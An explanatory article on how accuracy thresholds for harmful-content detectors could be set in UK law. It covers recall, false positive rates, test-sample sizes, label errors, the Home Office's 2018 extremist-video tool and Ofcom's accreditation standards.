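# Numeric accuracy thresholds in AI safety regulation

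## How accuracy is measured and how a law can require it

A numeric accuracy threshold is a minimum level of measured performance, such as 95 percent, that a law or regulator requires of a tool. In AI safety regulation, the tools are mostly detectors, which are programs that sort illegal images from legal ones, underage users from adults, or chatbot users in crisis from other users. Governments increasingly require companies to run them. In November 2026 the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, announced that some online services will have to use automated tools to look for previously unidentified child abuse images. Ofcom expects the duty to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves it, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026). Ofcom is also considering whether to direct certain services to use specific technologies that it judges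 effective, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

A legislator who requires a tool to detect harm must decide whether to specify how often it must succeed. Ofcom's rules already call for "highly effective" age checks in the UK. In June 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, asked Ofcom for a rapid assessment of what that phrase should mean when a service has to determine whether someone is over 16. Her letter contained no benchmark, according to *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what 'highly effective age assurance' looks like*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, has proposed that systems keep more than 95 percent of under-18s, and more than 99 percent of under-16s, away from the content that UK law treats as most harmful to children.

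Whether such a figure is useful depends on what it is a percentage of. The Online Safety Act 2023, the UK statute that gives Ofcom its powers in this area, provides for "minimum standards of accuracy" for tools that detect terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, but does not define accuracy. Ofcom therefore had to work out what the word could mean, and set out its findings in a consultation, *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024).

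### The measures

All the usual accuracy measures are calculated from a table called a confusion matrix. Its rows show what each case actually is, and its columns show what the tool decided. Ofcom's consultation gives an example with 100 items, of which five are illegal and 95 are harmless. An imaginary tool classifies 90 correctly and finds all five illegal items, so its ten mistakes are all harmless items that it flagged.

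| | Tool flags the item | Tool does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 5 (true positives) | 0 (false negatives) | 5 |
| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 85 (true negatives) | 95 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Ofcom then adds a second imaginary tool, which labels every item harmless. The next table applies the standard measures to both tools. The definitions match the glossary to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), except that the glossary omits prevalence, which has its ordinary statistical meaning here. "Harmful" covers whatever the tool is meant to find, even if the person has done no harm, such as a child who tries to open an adult site.

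| Measure | Definition | Tool that finds all five | Tool that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases, harmful and harmless together, that the tool classifies correctly | 90% (90 of 100) | 95% (95 of 100) |
| Recall | Share of truly harmful cases that the tool detects | 100% (5 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly flags | 10.5% (10 of 95) | 0% (0 of 95) |
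| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly harmful | 33% (5 of 15) | Undefined, since it flags nothing |
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are truly harmful | 5% (5 of 100) | 5% (5 of 100) |

Doctors call recall "sensitivity", and engineers often call it the true positive rate. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. The tool that finds all five has a specificity of 89.5 percent.

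A law that demanded 95 percent accuracy would admit the tool that flags nothing and shut out the tool that finds every illegal item. The reason is plain once accuracy is broken into its parts:

accuracy = (prevalence × recall) + ((1 − prevalence) × specificity)

At a prevalence of 5 percent, recall makes up one twentieth of the weight in the accuracy score, and performance on harmless items makes up the rest. A tool that flags nothing has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence, so its score rises as the harm gets rarer. If one item in 1,000 were illegal, the tool would be 99.9 percent accurate. Ofcom raised this example because terrorism and CSEA content make up a small share of what people post online.

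Accuracy is misleading when one kind of case heavily outnumbers the other. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a spam filter in its guidance *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023, under review since a change in the law in June 2025). If 90 percent of the messages reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90 percent accurate, but no genuine message gets through.

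Recall and the false positive rate avoid this problem because each is calculated from a single row of the confusion matrix. Adding a million harmless items to the test does not change recall, and it does not change the false positive rate as long as the new items resemble the old. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it changes with prevalence. Suppose the tool that finds all five is used on a platform where one item in 1,000 is illegal, with the same recall and false positive rate as before. In every 1,000 items, it would catch the illegal one and wrongly flag about 105 of the other 999. Its precision would fall from 33 percent to less than 1 percent, although the tool had not changed. Precision still matters in practice because it determines how much of a moderator's queue is worth reading and how likely it is that a person whose photograph the tool has flagged did anything wrong.

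Some scores combine several of these measures. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum; for the tool that finds all five, it is 0.5. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. Ofcom judged both scores more balanced than precision or recall alone, but concluded that no single metric is enough. It warned that both can be misleading when the number of true positives is very small, as it is with terrorism and CSEA data.

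### The cut-off

Most detectors built on machine learning have many possible recalls and false positive rates, unlike the tools described so far, which have one of each. Such a detector gives each case a score and flags the case if the score is above a cut-off, which somebody has to choose. Its recall and false positive rate depend on that choice. In its glossary, Ofcom calls the cut-off a "confidence threshold", which is easy to confuse with the numeric threshold in a legal rule.

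The figures below are invented. They describe a single tool tested once on 1,000 items, 50 harmful and 950 harmless. Only the cut-off differs from row to row.

| Cut-off | Harmful items found (of 50) | Harmless items flagged (of 950) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flags everything) | 50 | 950 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 49 | 190 | 98% | 20% | 21% | 80.9% |
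| 0.6 | 42 | 38 | 84% | 4% | 53% | 95.4% |
| 0.9 | 25 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 93% | 97.3% |
| 1 (flags nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 95% |

The developer of this tool could truthfully advertise 98 percent recall or a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, but no customer could get both at the same cut-off. Accuracy is highest at a cut-off of 0.9, where the tool misses half of the harmful items, so a developer who tuned the product to pass an accuracy test would be inclined to choose that setting.

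A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a tool's recall against its false positive rate at every cut-off. Changing the cut-off only moves the tool along its curve. To raise recall without more false positives, the developer has to build a tool with a better curve, which is much harder than changing the cut-off.

A developer can therefore meet any threshold on recall alone by flagging everything, and any limit on the false positive rate alone by flagging nothing. As Biometric Update quotes them, the trade body's age-check figures are a threshold on recall, with children as the cases to find, so a website could meet them by turning away every visitor. Kendall raised the opposite error when she asked Ofcom to make every effort not to exclude people who are old enough but have no passport or driving licence, though she put no number on it. To constrain anybody, a numeric rule has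 to require both a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate at the same cut-off, preferably the one the service uses when it runs the tool.

The right cut-off depends on what happens after the tool flags something. In response to Ofcom's requests for information, some companies said they act directly on the tool's output and want very few false positives. Others said they send everything it flags to human reviewers, and they accept low precision in return for high recall and still consider such a tool "accurate" for its purpose. The harm from each kind of error also varies. In the ICO's example of software that filters job applications, a false positive leads to a wasted interview, while a false negative means a qualified person loses the chance of a job. A law that sets one pair of accuracy thresholds fixes this trade-off for every service, whether or not the service has reviewers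 to catch mistakes.

### The test behind the number

Even a well-chosen pair of numbers describes performance only on a particular set of test cases. Ofcom named three conditions for those cases. They should resemble the content the tool will be used on. They should be new to the tool, since a model tested on data too similar to its training data can score exceptionally well and then fail on anything unfamiliar. Each case also needs a correct label, harmful or harmless, which requires people to agree on the answer. For terrorism content they often do not, because no definition of terrorism is universally accepted. The ICO makes the same point about offensive posts, noting that a tool can look highly accurate when it has only reproduced the average opinion of the people who labelled the data. The test also needs enough cases to support the claimed accuracy, and a claim of 99.999 percent needs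 far more than a claim of 95 percent.

For these reasons, scores from different datasets often cannot be compared, and outsiders can seldom check a score that a developer reports about its own product. Ofcom concluded that any threshold would have to be tied to a specific, standardised test and could not be applied to tests that other organisations run. A suitable threshold also depends on the kind of tool. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of images already known to be illegal. Ofcom would expect it to outperform a machine-learning classifier on known images, but it cannot detect new ones. A recall of 95 percent might therefore be disappointing for a hash-matching tool but very good for a classifier that has to recognise new images.

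An accuracy score can also become outdated. People change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the tool itself, so a model that did well on last year's cases may do worse on this year's. The ICO advises organisations to monitor this drift and to decide for themselves how much drift should trigger retraining.

### Forms of legal requirement

Lawmakers can take on all of this detail, some of it, or none. The main options are these:

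- A prescribed threshold is a figure that a law, a minister or a regulator fixes in advance; outside AI, Ofcom's rules in 2023 required Royal Mail, the UK's postal operator, to deliver 93 percent of first class letters within one working day, according to a notice on the government procurement site Find a Tender.
- A benchmarked threshold is a figure that the regulator calculates from how comparable products score on the same test, so that it can rise as the products improve.
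- A duty to declare measured performance obliges the developer to test the tool and disclose the results, and leaves it to buyers, users or regulators to judge whether they are good enough.
- An audit of evidence, which Ofcom calls an audit-based assessment, grades the developer's evidence and procedures without testing the tool against a required error rate.
- An open standard is a phrase such as "appropriate", "highly effective" or "sufficiently accurate", whose meaning regulators and courts work out afterwards.

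A rule can contain numeric pass marks without setting an accuracy threshold. The draft standards that Ofcom published in May 2026 set pass marks of 80, 60 and 40 out of 100 for the quality of a developer's evidence, but they set no minimum detection rate. The example questions published alongside the draft would require every developer to report a false positive rate, but they set no maximum. A developer could also earn credit for documenting how it chose its confidence thresholds and traded precision against recall.

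All of these forms concern a tool's performance, whereas a risk threshold is a ceiling on the probability or amount of harm that a society will accept. A detector with 95 percent recall misses five harmful items on a site that receives 100 of them and 50,000 on a site that receives a million, so the same performance can keep harm below the ceiling on one site but leave it far above the ceiling on another.

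The forms also differ in who chooses the numbers, and when. With a prescribed threshold, public authorities choose the number before they have seen the products' results. With a benchmarked threshold, they choose a formula that sets the number from the results of products on the market. A duty to declare lets the developer pick the measure and cut-off that make its tool look best, unless the rule specifies them. Regulators can also combine the forms. Ofcom's 2024 consultation proposed an audit with an optional second stage of testing against benchmarked thresholds, but its final advice to the government in 2026 kept only the audit.

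## What each additional nine means for risk, testing and feasibility

Engineers describe very reliable systems by counting the nines in their success rate, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.999 percent is five. Each extra nine means removing nine out of every ten remaining errors. How much harm that prevents depends on how much material a service handles and how much of it is harmful.

### Expected harm

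Multiplying four quantities gives an estimate of the harm that gets past a detector:

expected harm = volume × prevalence × miss rate × severity

Volume is the number of cases the tool checks in a given period. The miss rate is one minus recall, and severity is the average harm from a missed case. A rule on recall controls only the miss rate.

Take an invented messaging service that carries one billion messages a day, of which 10,000 are illegal.

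| Recall | Illegal messages missed | Fewer misses than in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 a day | |
| 99% | 100 a day | 400 a day |
| 99.9% | 10 a day | 90 a day |
| 99.99% | 1 a day | 9 a day |
| 99.999% | 1 every ten days | 0.9 a day |

Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent prevents four times as many misses as the next three nines combined. The last nine prevents less than one missed message a day, which hardly matters if the message is an insult but may matter a great deal if it arranges an attack.

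The formula also assumes that the tool misses grave and trivial cases equally often. If it tends to miss the grave ones, the true harm is greater than the formula predicts. Calculating the harm separately for each kind of case corrects this. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar method for the camera in a car's emergency braking system: estimate the chance of failure under glare, with a scratched lens and with an ageing sensor, weight each by how often the condition occurs, and require the total to stay below a limit.

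False alarms require a separate calculation. The next table keeps recall at 95 percent, so the tool catches 9,500 illegal messages a day in every row.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 million | 0.02% |
| 1% | about 10 million | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10,000 | 49% |

If one reviewer can check 1,000 messages a day, the service needs about 50,000 reviewers for the top row of the table and about 20 for the bottom row. When harmful messages are this rare, the tool is usable only if it has enough nines of accuracy on harmless ones.

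A useless tool would again meet a threshold of 99.999 percent accuracy. On this service, a filter that flags nothing would make 10,000 mistakes a day and just pass, while the tool in the last row would make about 10,500 and narrowly fail.

In practice, the volume and prevalence may be unknown. A messaging service can count its messages, but it can only estimate how many are illegal, because nobody has counted the ones its detector missed. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that counts of AI harms can't be interpreted without the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much. Self-driving cars are an exception because regulators can count the miles driven.

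According to Santoro, hospitals could count every output of an AI system, every decision a clinician makes with its help, or every patient encounter in which it is running. The choice changes the number of nines. Suppose one hospital stay triggers 200 outputs, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right. The chance of at least one error during the stay is then about 18 percent. A law requiring 99.9 percent accuracy would therefore have to specify the unit being counted.

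### How many test cases a proof takes

A tool that makes no errors in testing may still make errors later. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how high its true error rate could be.

Call the true error rate p. The chance that the tool gets one randomly drawn case right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the error rate at which a test with no errors would happen only 5 percent of the time:

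(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The tester can then say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 95 percent describes the reliability of the test, not the tool's performance. The values in the table are exact solutions to the first equation.

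| Success rate to be shown | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

The rule is well established in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. Drug regulators' guidance also relies on the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which notes that it applies to subgroups as well. Testing AI tools by subgroup would be expensive, because a regulator who wanted proof of 99.999 percent recall in each of ten languages would need about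 300,000 harmful cases in each language.

Passing such a test is harder than the table suggests. A tool whose true success rate is exactly 99.999 percent averages three errors in 300,000 cases and has only a 5 percent chance of making none. To have an even chance of passing, it needs a true error rate of about one in 430,000, more than four times better than the rule requires. The regulator could allow one error, but the test would then need about 474,000 cases to support the same conclusion.

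Harmless cases are easy to collect, so a developer can often test for a very low false positive rate. Recall is harder to test because every case has to be harmful. To collect 300,000 cases, the hypothetical service would need every illegal message sent over 30 days, and finding them all would take a detector that misses nothing. A sample of messages caught by its existing tool would leave out the ones the tool missed, which are the most important to test. The cases also have to be independent, since 10,000 copies of one video test the tool on only one video.

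Some statisticians think the rule wastes information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian method, which combines the test result with what people already know about the risk, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the caution compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds. These are good reasons for an engineer choosing between designs to prefer the Bayesian method. A regulator, however, would have to decide whose prior knowledge to count, and the developer, who usually knows the most, also has the most to gain from an optimistic estimate.

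Levy and Perl suggest generating test cases by computer. A public authority would set a maximum failure probability and a range of conditions. Software would then take inputs that the tool already classifies correctly, vary them at random within that range, and estimate how often the classification changes. Their worked example on braking uses aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but they did not certify a real system.

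The scheme needs no access to the model's internals, and its sample size can be calculated in advance, both of which would suit a regulator. But it starts from inputs that the tool gets right, so it measures how stable those answers are and leaves out inputs that the tool already gets wrong. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and anything outside the chosen range of conditions. The method assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, which is often untrue when the test adds random typos to a language model's input.

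The scheme still requires large samples. To bound the average failure rate, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that does not account for how rare the failures are. Estimating an average to within 0.001 percentage points with 95 percent confidence then takes about 15 billion inputs.

### The floor set by wrong labels

All of these calculations assume that the tester knows which cases are harmful. If 1 percent of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect tool will disagree with 1 percent of them and appear to be 99 percent accurate. When the tool's mistakes and the labellers' mistakes are independent, the apparent error rate is roughly the sum of the two rates. A tool with a true error rate of 0.001 percent would appear to have an error rate of about 1.001 percent, and nobody could distinguish it from a perfect one. Adding test cases does not help, since a perfect tool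 tested on 300,000 cases would still appear to make about 3,000 errors.

Rare harms make the problem worse. Suppose a tester labels a random sample of one million messages from the invented service. Ten are illegal, but the labellers also mark 0.1 percent of the harmless ones as illegal, which adds about 1,000. A perfect tool flags only the ten, so it appears to miss the other 1,000, and its measured recall is about 1 percent.

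Wrong test labels can also make a tool seem more accurate than it is if its training labels contain the same mistakes, as in the ICO's example of offensive posts.

Recent work suggests that label errors in safety data are far more common than one in 100,000. *Protect* (2025), a paper on safety filters for business AI systems, found that many labels in the public datasets it used came from matching keywords and ignored context. It cites earlier controlled studies in which about 5 percent of posts had the wrong label when the labellers ignored context. In *VModA* (2025), a study of image moderation, people rechecked memes from two well-known collections and rejected the original label for 525 of 683 in one and 356 of 489 in the other. These counts cover only the rechecked memes, so they are not error rates for the whole collections. Some of the rejected labels may also reflect a different view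 of what is hateful.

Disagreements of that kind can't be corrected like clerical errors, and a developer cannot achieve 99.999 percent recall of a category while its members are in dispute. *Safety-Flag* (2026) brings together seven tests for AI moderators that define unsafe content differently. One contains harmless requests that look dangerous, another everyday moral judgments, and a third veiled attacks on social groups. For *PolyGuard* (2025), a moderation tool that covers 17 languages, the developers had an AI model label some of the test prompts twice, under the policies of two existing safety classifiers, which produced two sets of "correct" answers to the same prompts.

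A tester can reduce the plain mistakes by rechecking every case where the tool and the label disagree, but this misses cases where both are wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) cautions that relabelling may fail to correct errors and may introduce new ones.

These remaining cases matter more as the tools improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of ordinary photograph collections, cites earlier research showing that images every model gets wrong are disproportionately mislabelled or impossible to classify. The compilers of one collection of difficult images removed 2,280 with debatable labels and still estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were wrong. Difficult images are an extreme case, but the last few errors of a very good detector are also likely to be difficult cases.

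### The Home Office's extremist-video detector

In February 2018, the UK government publicised an accuracy figure above four nines. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* announced a tool that could "automatically detect 94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy". Daesh is another name for the Islamic State group. ASI Data Science, a private company, built the tool with £600,000 of public money and trained it on more than 1,000 Daesh videos.

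The 94 percent figure was recall, and the 99.995 percent figure was specificity, the share of harmless videos that the tool left alone. The developer, now trading as Faculty, calls the specificity figure a "true negative rate" in a techUK case study, *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), and on its own page, *Decision intelligence for counter terrorism*. Both figures depended on a cut-off. In *UK Government announces tool to detect and block extremist videos*, the security writer Cluley quoted a BBC report that the tool could be "configured to detect" 94 percent.

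Techdirt's *UK's New 'Extremist Content' Filter Will Probably Just End Up Clogged* (2018) cites the news site The Register's calculation of what the figures would mean for a million videos, 100 of them from Daesh. The tool would catch 94, miss six and wrongly flag about 50 others. Its precision would be 65 percent, which is very good for such a rare target. Its overall accuracy would be 99.994 percent, barely above the 99.99 percent of a tool that flagged nothing. If only ten of the million videos came from Daesh, precision would fall to about 16 percent.

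The UK government misread its own figure when it said that if the tool checked a million random videos, "only 50 would require additional human review". Those 50 are the false alarms, and a reviewer has to look at every flagged video to find them, which means 144 videos in The Register's example. The Home Office and ASI admitted the mistake, according to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, but the sentence still appears in the government's National Security Capability Review of March 2018. Faculty's 2022 case study repeats the error, giving 250 videos for review per five million uploads. In the headline of The Next Web's *This algorithm can spot extremist propaganda with 94 percent accuracy* (2018), "accuracy" refers to the other figure, 94 percent.

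The choice of test videos mattered more than the wording. Channel 4 reported that the 99.995 percent figure came from a random sample, and most random videos look nothing like propaganda. The people most at risk of a false alarm were journalists and researchers who post footage of the war in Syria. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, had already seen YouTube's software delete his videos as extremist. Suppose a million harmless videos include 1,000 war reports, and the tool flags 40 of those and ten of the others. Its overall false positive rate is still 0.005 percent, but for war reports it is 4 percent.

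ASI said it had tested the tool on the videos most likely to trick it, but the government's figure did not include that test. When Channel 4 asked whether the tool flagged footage of the Syrian conflict more often, ASI's John Gibson said he did not know with confidence, though the company had trained the model hard to avoid this. The 94 percent figure also came from a narrow set of videos. Gibson said the company had concentrated on official and semi-official Daesh productions, and suggested that the set might not include supporters' homemade videos.

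Nobody outside the project could check either figure. The Home Office did not reveal the training data or the criteria for labelling a video as a target, according to The Conversation's *Online extremism*, and its announcement did not include the number of test videos. The Next Web reported that reporters saw the tool at work but were not allowed to disclose its method. An academic argued, in comments published by the University of Kent, that revealing which videos the tool missed would help the people who make them. The same secrecy would be awkward in a law, because a company required to run the tool would have to trust its accuracy without being able to check it.

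Even with complete openness, ASI could not have shown that its tool's recall reached many nines. If it had set aside 1,000 Daesh videos for testing and the tool had caught them all, the rule of three would have supported a claim of at most 99.7 percent recall. Showing a specificity of 99.995 percent takes about 60,000 harmless videos with no false alarms, and any video site could supply that many videos.

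Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, did not rule out a law forcing companies to use the tool, although the government said it had no current plans for one. According to Faculty's case study, by 2022 all the major video platforms had built their own detectors, and law enforcement had become the main user of Faculty's tool. The episode is good evidence that a developer can reach a very low false positive rate on random videos when the target is narrow and has a distinctive style. It is much weaker support for requiring several nines of recall for terrorist content in general.

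### New material and people who adapt

A detector's score can fall sharply when the test changes. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces RobloxGuard-Eval, a test with finer harm categories than most earlier ones. Most existing safety classifiers scored poorly on it, including some that had done well on standard tests, and the F1 scores of some fell below 30 percent. Part of the drop may come from the new definitions of harm, because a classifier built for one policy will be marked wrong wherever the test's policy differs. A law with its own definition of illegal content would create the same problem.

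Other results are more encouraging. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a classifier on topics that had been removed from its training data. In three of four cases, it did about as well as a version trained on every topic. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2 percent. The classifier had evidently learned something general about unsafe requests, though all the prompts came from one dataset, so only the topic was new. The three good results could somewhat reassure a regulator, but nobody could have predicted the fourth from the classifier's average score.

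A detector's test score is an average over collected cases, and it predicts performance on new cases only if they are drawn in much the same way. People trying to evade the detector do not send typical cases. They can try several versions of the same material, keep the one that gets through and share it with others.

Suppose a tool has 95 percent recall and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 51 percent. At 99.999 percent recall, reaching the same chance takes about 69,000 attempts, so the extra nines do make evasion harder. But once one version gets through, every exact copy will too until someone updates the tool. If that version makes up a tenth of all the harmful material on the service, recall falls to about 90 percent, even for a tool that scored 99.999 percent in testing.

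Small changes can affect a system even when nobody designed them to defeat it. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a request switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A regulator could ask specialists to attack the tool and report how much effort they needed. The result would be useful, but it would depend on the attackers' skill and time, so it would not be a recall figure like those in the tables above.

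### Combining filters

Services often run several detectors, and multiplying their miss rates gives a very low combined rate, though this calculation assumes that the misses are independent. On that assumption, if a harmful case has to get past two fairly ordinary filters that each miss 1 percent of such cases, the combined miss rate would be 0.01 percent, giving 99.99 percent recall.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the second filter is no more likely than usual to miss a case that the first has missed. The general formula is:

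combined miss rate = miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second on cases that the first missed

If the second filter misses half of what the first missed, the combined miss rate is 0.5 percent and recall is 99.5 percent. If both miss exactly the same cases, recall stays at 99 percent. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two filters' failures gives a combined miss rate of about 0.11 percent, eleven times the rate for independent filters.

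Different filters are likely to miss some of the same content, because developers often train on the same public datasets and a blurred image or a coded phrase is hard for every tool. *Hard or Mislabeled?* cites research that found photographs every model gets wrong. Such photographs would be extremely rare if models failed independently, although wrong labels explain some of them. Two filters that work in different ways may share fewer errors. But if one is a hash matcher, which recognises only known images, only the other can catch new ones.

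A second filter also increases false positives if the service acts whenever either filter flags a case. If each filter has a false positive rate of 1 percent and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is nearly 2 percent. If the service acts only when both filters flag a case, the combined false positive rate falls to 0.01 percent, but recall drops to about 98 percent. Adding human reviewers who see only flagged cases is similar to requiring both filters to agree, because the reviewers can remove false alarms but never see the harmful cases the filter missed.

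A developer who claims 99.99 percent recall for two filters together has to test them together. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 harmful cases with none getting past both. Testing each filter separately takes only about 300, but those tests don't show whether the filters' misses are independent, which multiplying their miss rates assumes.

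## The UK standards for tools that detect terrorism and child abuse content

Ofcom faced most of these difficulties when it advised the UK government on the "minimum standards of accuracy" that a detector must meet before Ofcom can order a company to use it. It chose to grade developers' evidence instead of setting a minimum detection rate.

### Who sets the standards

Section 121 of the Act allows Ofcom to issue a Technology Notice, a binding order to a social media, messaging or search company to deal with terrorism or CSEA content. Terrorism notices can cover only what users share publicly, while CSEA notices can also cover private messages. A notice can require the company to use a particular tool for up to three years, but only if the tool is accredited. For CSEA content, Ofcom can instead require the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool that meets the standards.

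Under section 125, the regulator, Ofcom, advises on the standards, and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology approves and publishes them. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, then assesses individual products against the standards if their developers choose to apply.

Accreditation only adds a tool to the list that Ofcom may choose from. Before it issues a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a "skilled person", warn the company, consider its reply, and satisfy itself that the notice is necessary and proportionate. It must also consider how common the illegal content is on the service and the effects on privacy and free expression. The company can appeal to a tribunal. Ofcom's case against numeric thresholds depends heavily on these later steps, because it prefers to judge a tool's performance once it knows which service will run it.

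The government told Parliament that Technology Notices needed strong safeguards for users' rights. According to Ofcom, accreditation was one of these safeguards, meant to reduce the risk of tools flagging lawful content. A maximum false positive rate would have been the most direct way to reduce that risk.

### From the first workshop to the published standards

In October 2023, Ofcom invited 30 organisations to a workshop run by the research company Ipsos. (A later Ofcom document dates it to December.) According to Ofcom, everyone there agreed that setting minimum standards would be difficult, and that fixed thresholds might be inflexible and would not be enough by themselves to show how accurate a tool is. Most preferred a framework of principles or outcomes, but some worried that writing standards to accommodate emerging tools would draw attention away from which outcomes are acceptable.

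In early 2024, Ofcom used its legal powers to question ten companies that had developed detection tools. The companies did not agree on an acceptable level of performance, or even on whether to set a numeric minimum for their own products.

Ofcom published its proposals on 16 December 2024 and took responses until 10 March 2025. It proposed an audit for every tool, with testing against benchmarked thresholds as a possible second stage. It provisionally rejected prescribed thresholds. Between April and August 2025, the consultancy PUBLIC studied how the scheme could work in practice.

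Ofcom gave the government its final advice on 8 May 2026, recommending only the audit. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that day that Ofcom had rejected mandatory independent testing. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September 2026, following that advice.

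Ofcom still needs a working accreditation scheme before it can order a company to use a specific tool. In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), PUBLIC estimated that the scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up, and that each accreditation could then take 4 to 9 months. If the work began only when the government published the standards, the first tool would be accredited between about July 2027 and August 2028.

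### Ofcom's case against a prescribed number

Ofcom gave 95 percent precision and 75 percent recall as an example of a prescribed threshold, and offered four reasons for not setting one.

When Ofcom accredits a tool, it does not know which service will use it, or whether human reviewers and other tools will check the results, which affects how many false alarms are tolerable. Ofcom also wanted to avoid a threshold that would limit it to a narrow range of tools.

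Several responses to the consultation supported the point about deployment. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which receives companies' reports of child abuse material, suggested that assessors may need to examine a company's whole process, because using several tools together can affect the results. The social media company X asked for tools to be evaluated continuously on its own platform, not just on hypothetical services. Ofcom replied that it would consider testing a tool's compatibility with a particular service when preparing a notice.

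That is a good reason not to set one demanding number at accreditation. But Ofcom could put a number in the notice, when it knows which service will use the tool. It could also set a low minimum at accreditation to exclude tools that would be useless on any service. For example, a tool whose recall is no higher than its false positive rate does no better than flagging items at random, and human reviewers could not make good use of it.

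Ofcom's wish to have more tools to choose from is a less persuasive argument. Parliament required accreditation partly to limit which tools Ofcom could impose on companies, so a threshold that reduces the number of accredited tools is not necessarily flawed.

Ofcom was also concerned that the minister might need a separate threshold for every combination of tool, harm and setting. Workshop participants pointed out that a high threshold meant to protect private messages could be disproportionate for a tool that scans only public posts. In the consultation, one respondent wanted terrorism content treated separately, since it is harder to identify because it lacks standard definitions and hash databases and depends more on context. Another noted that a classifier built to find sexual extortion may label requests for child abuse images as harmless. Such a tool could do badly on a general CSEA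 test even if it works well for its own purpose.

These examples are a strong argument against a single universal number, but they do not rule out a set of numbers. Ofcom's plan for benchmarked thresholds had only ten priority categories: hashes, images, text, web addresses and video, each for CSEA and for terrorism. A minister could have prescribed numbers for each. Separating private from public content would raise the number of categories to 15, since terrorism notices cover only public content. Highly specialised tools would still fit badly, as Ofcom admitted they did in its own categories.

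Ofcom also argued that a percentage can mislead unless it refers to a specific dataset. Its example was precision, which changes with prevalence. To reach a given precision, a tool has to keep its false positive rate below this limit:

maximum false positive rate = recall × (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The next table applies the formula to Ofcom's example of 95 percent precision and 75 percent recall.

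| Share of test items that are illegal | Highest false positive rate that passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.004% |

The threshold is about 1,000 times stricter in the bottom row than in the top row, even though the wording is the same. A threshold on recall and the false positive rate would avoid this problem, but both measures would still depend on how difficult the test items were.

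Some respondents suggested ways to standardise the test. The NCA wanted test datasets to have explicit ratios of harmless to illegal material. It also thought testing every tool on the same data, including real abuse images, could help build trust, though it asked who would supply and store the images legally. Videntifier, which makes hash-matching software, suggested requiring developers to report results on named industry databases or giving them a standard test database.

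Ofcom did not adopt either idea. It said that even if it specified the database, it would have no straightforward way to know whether a developer had run the test honestly or had processed the data to improve the score. This is Ofcom's strongest objection. It applies to every numeric threshold when developers run their own tests, because a dishonest developer can meet any of them. Most of the objection disappears if an independent body tests every tool on the same data.

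Even a hash-matching tool that works perfectly will repeat any errors in its database. One respondent said there had been multiple false positives in outside hash databases, including the one run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. Ofcom replied that it would consider this before issuing a notice, and that the notice could require the use of specific databases.

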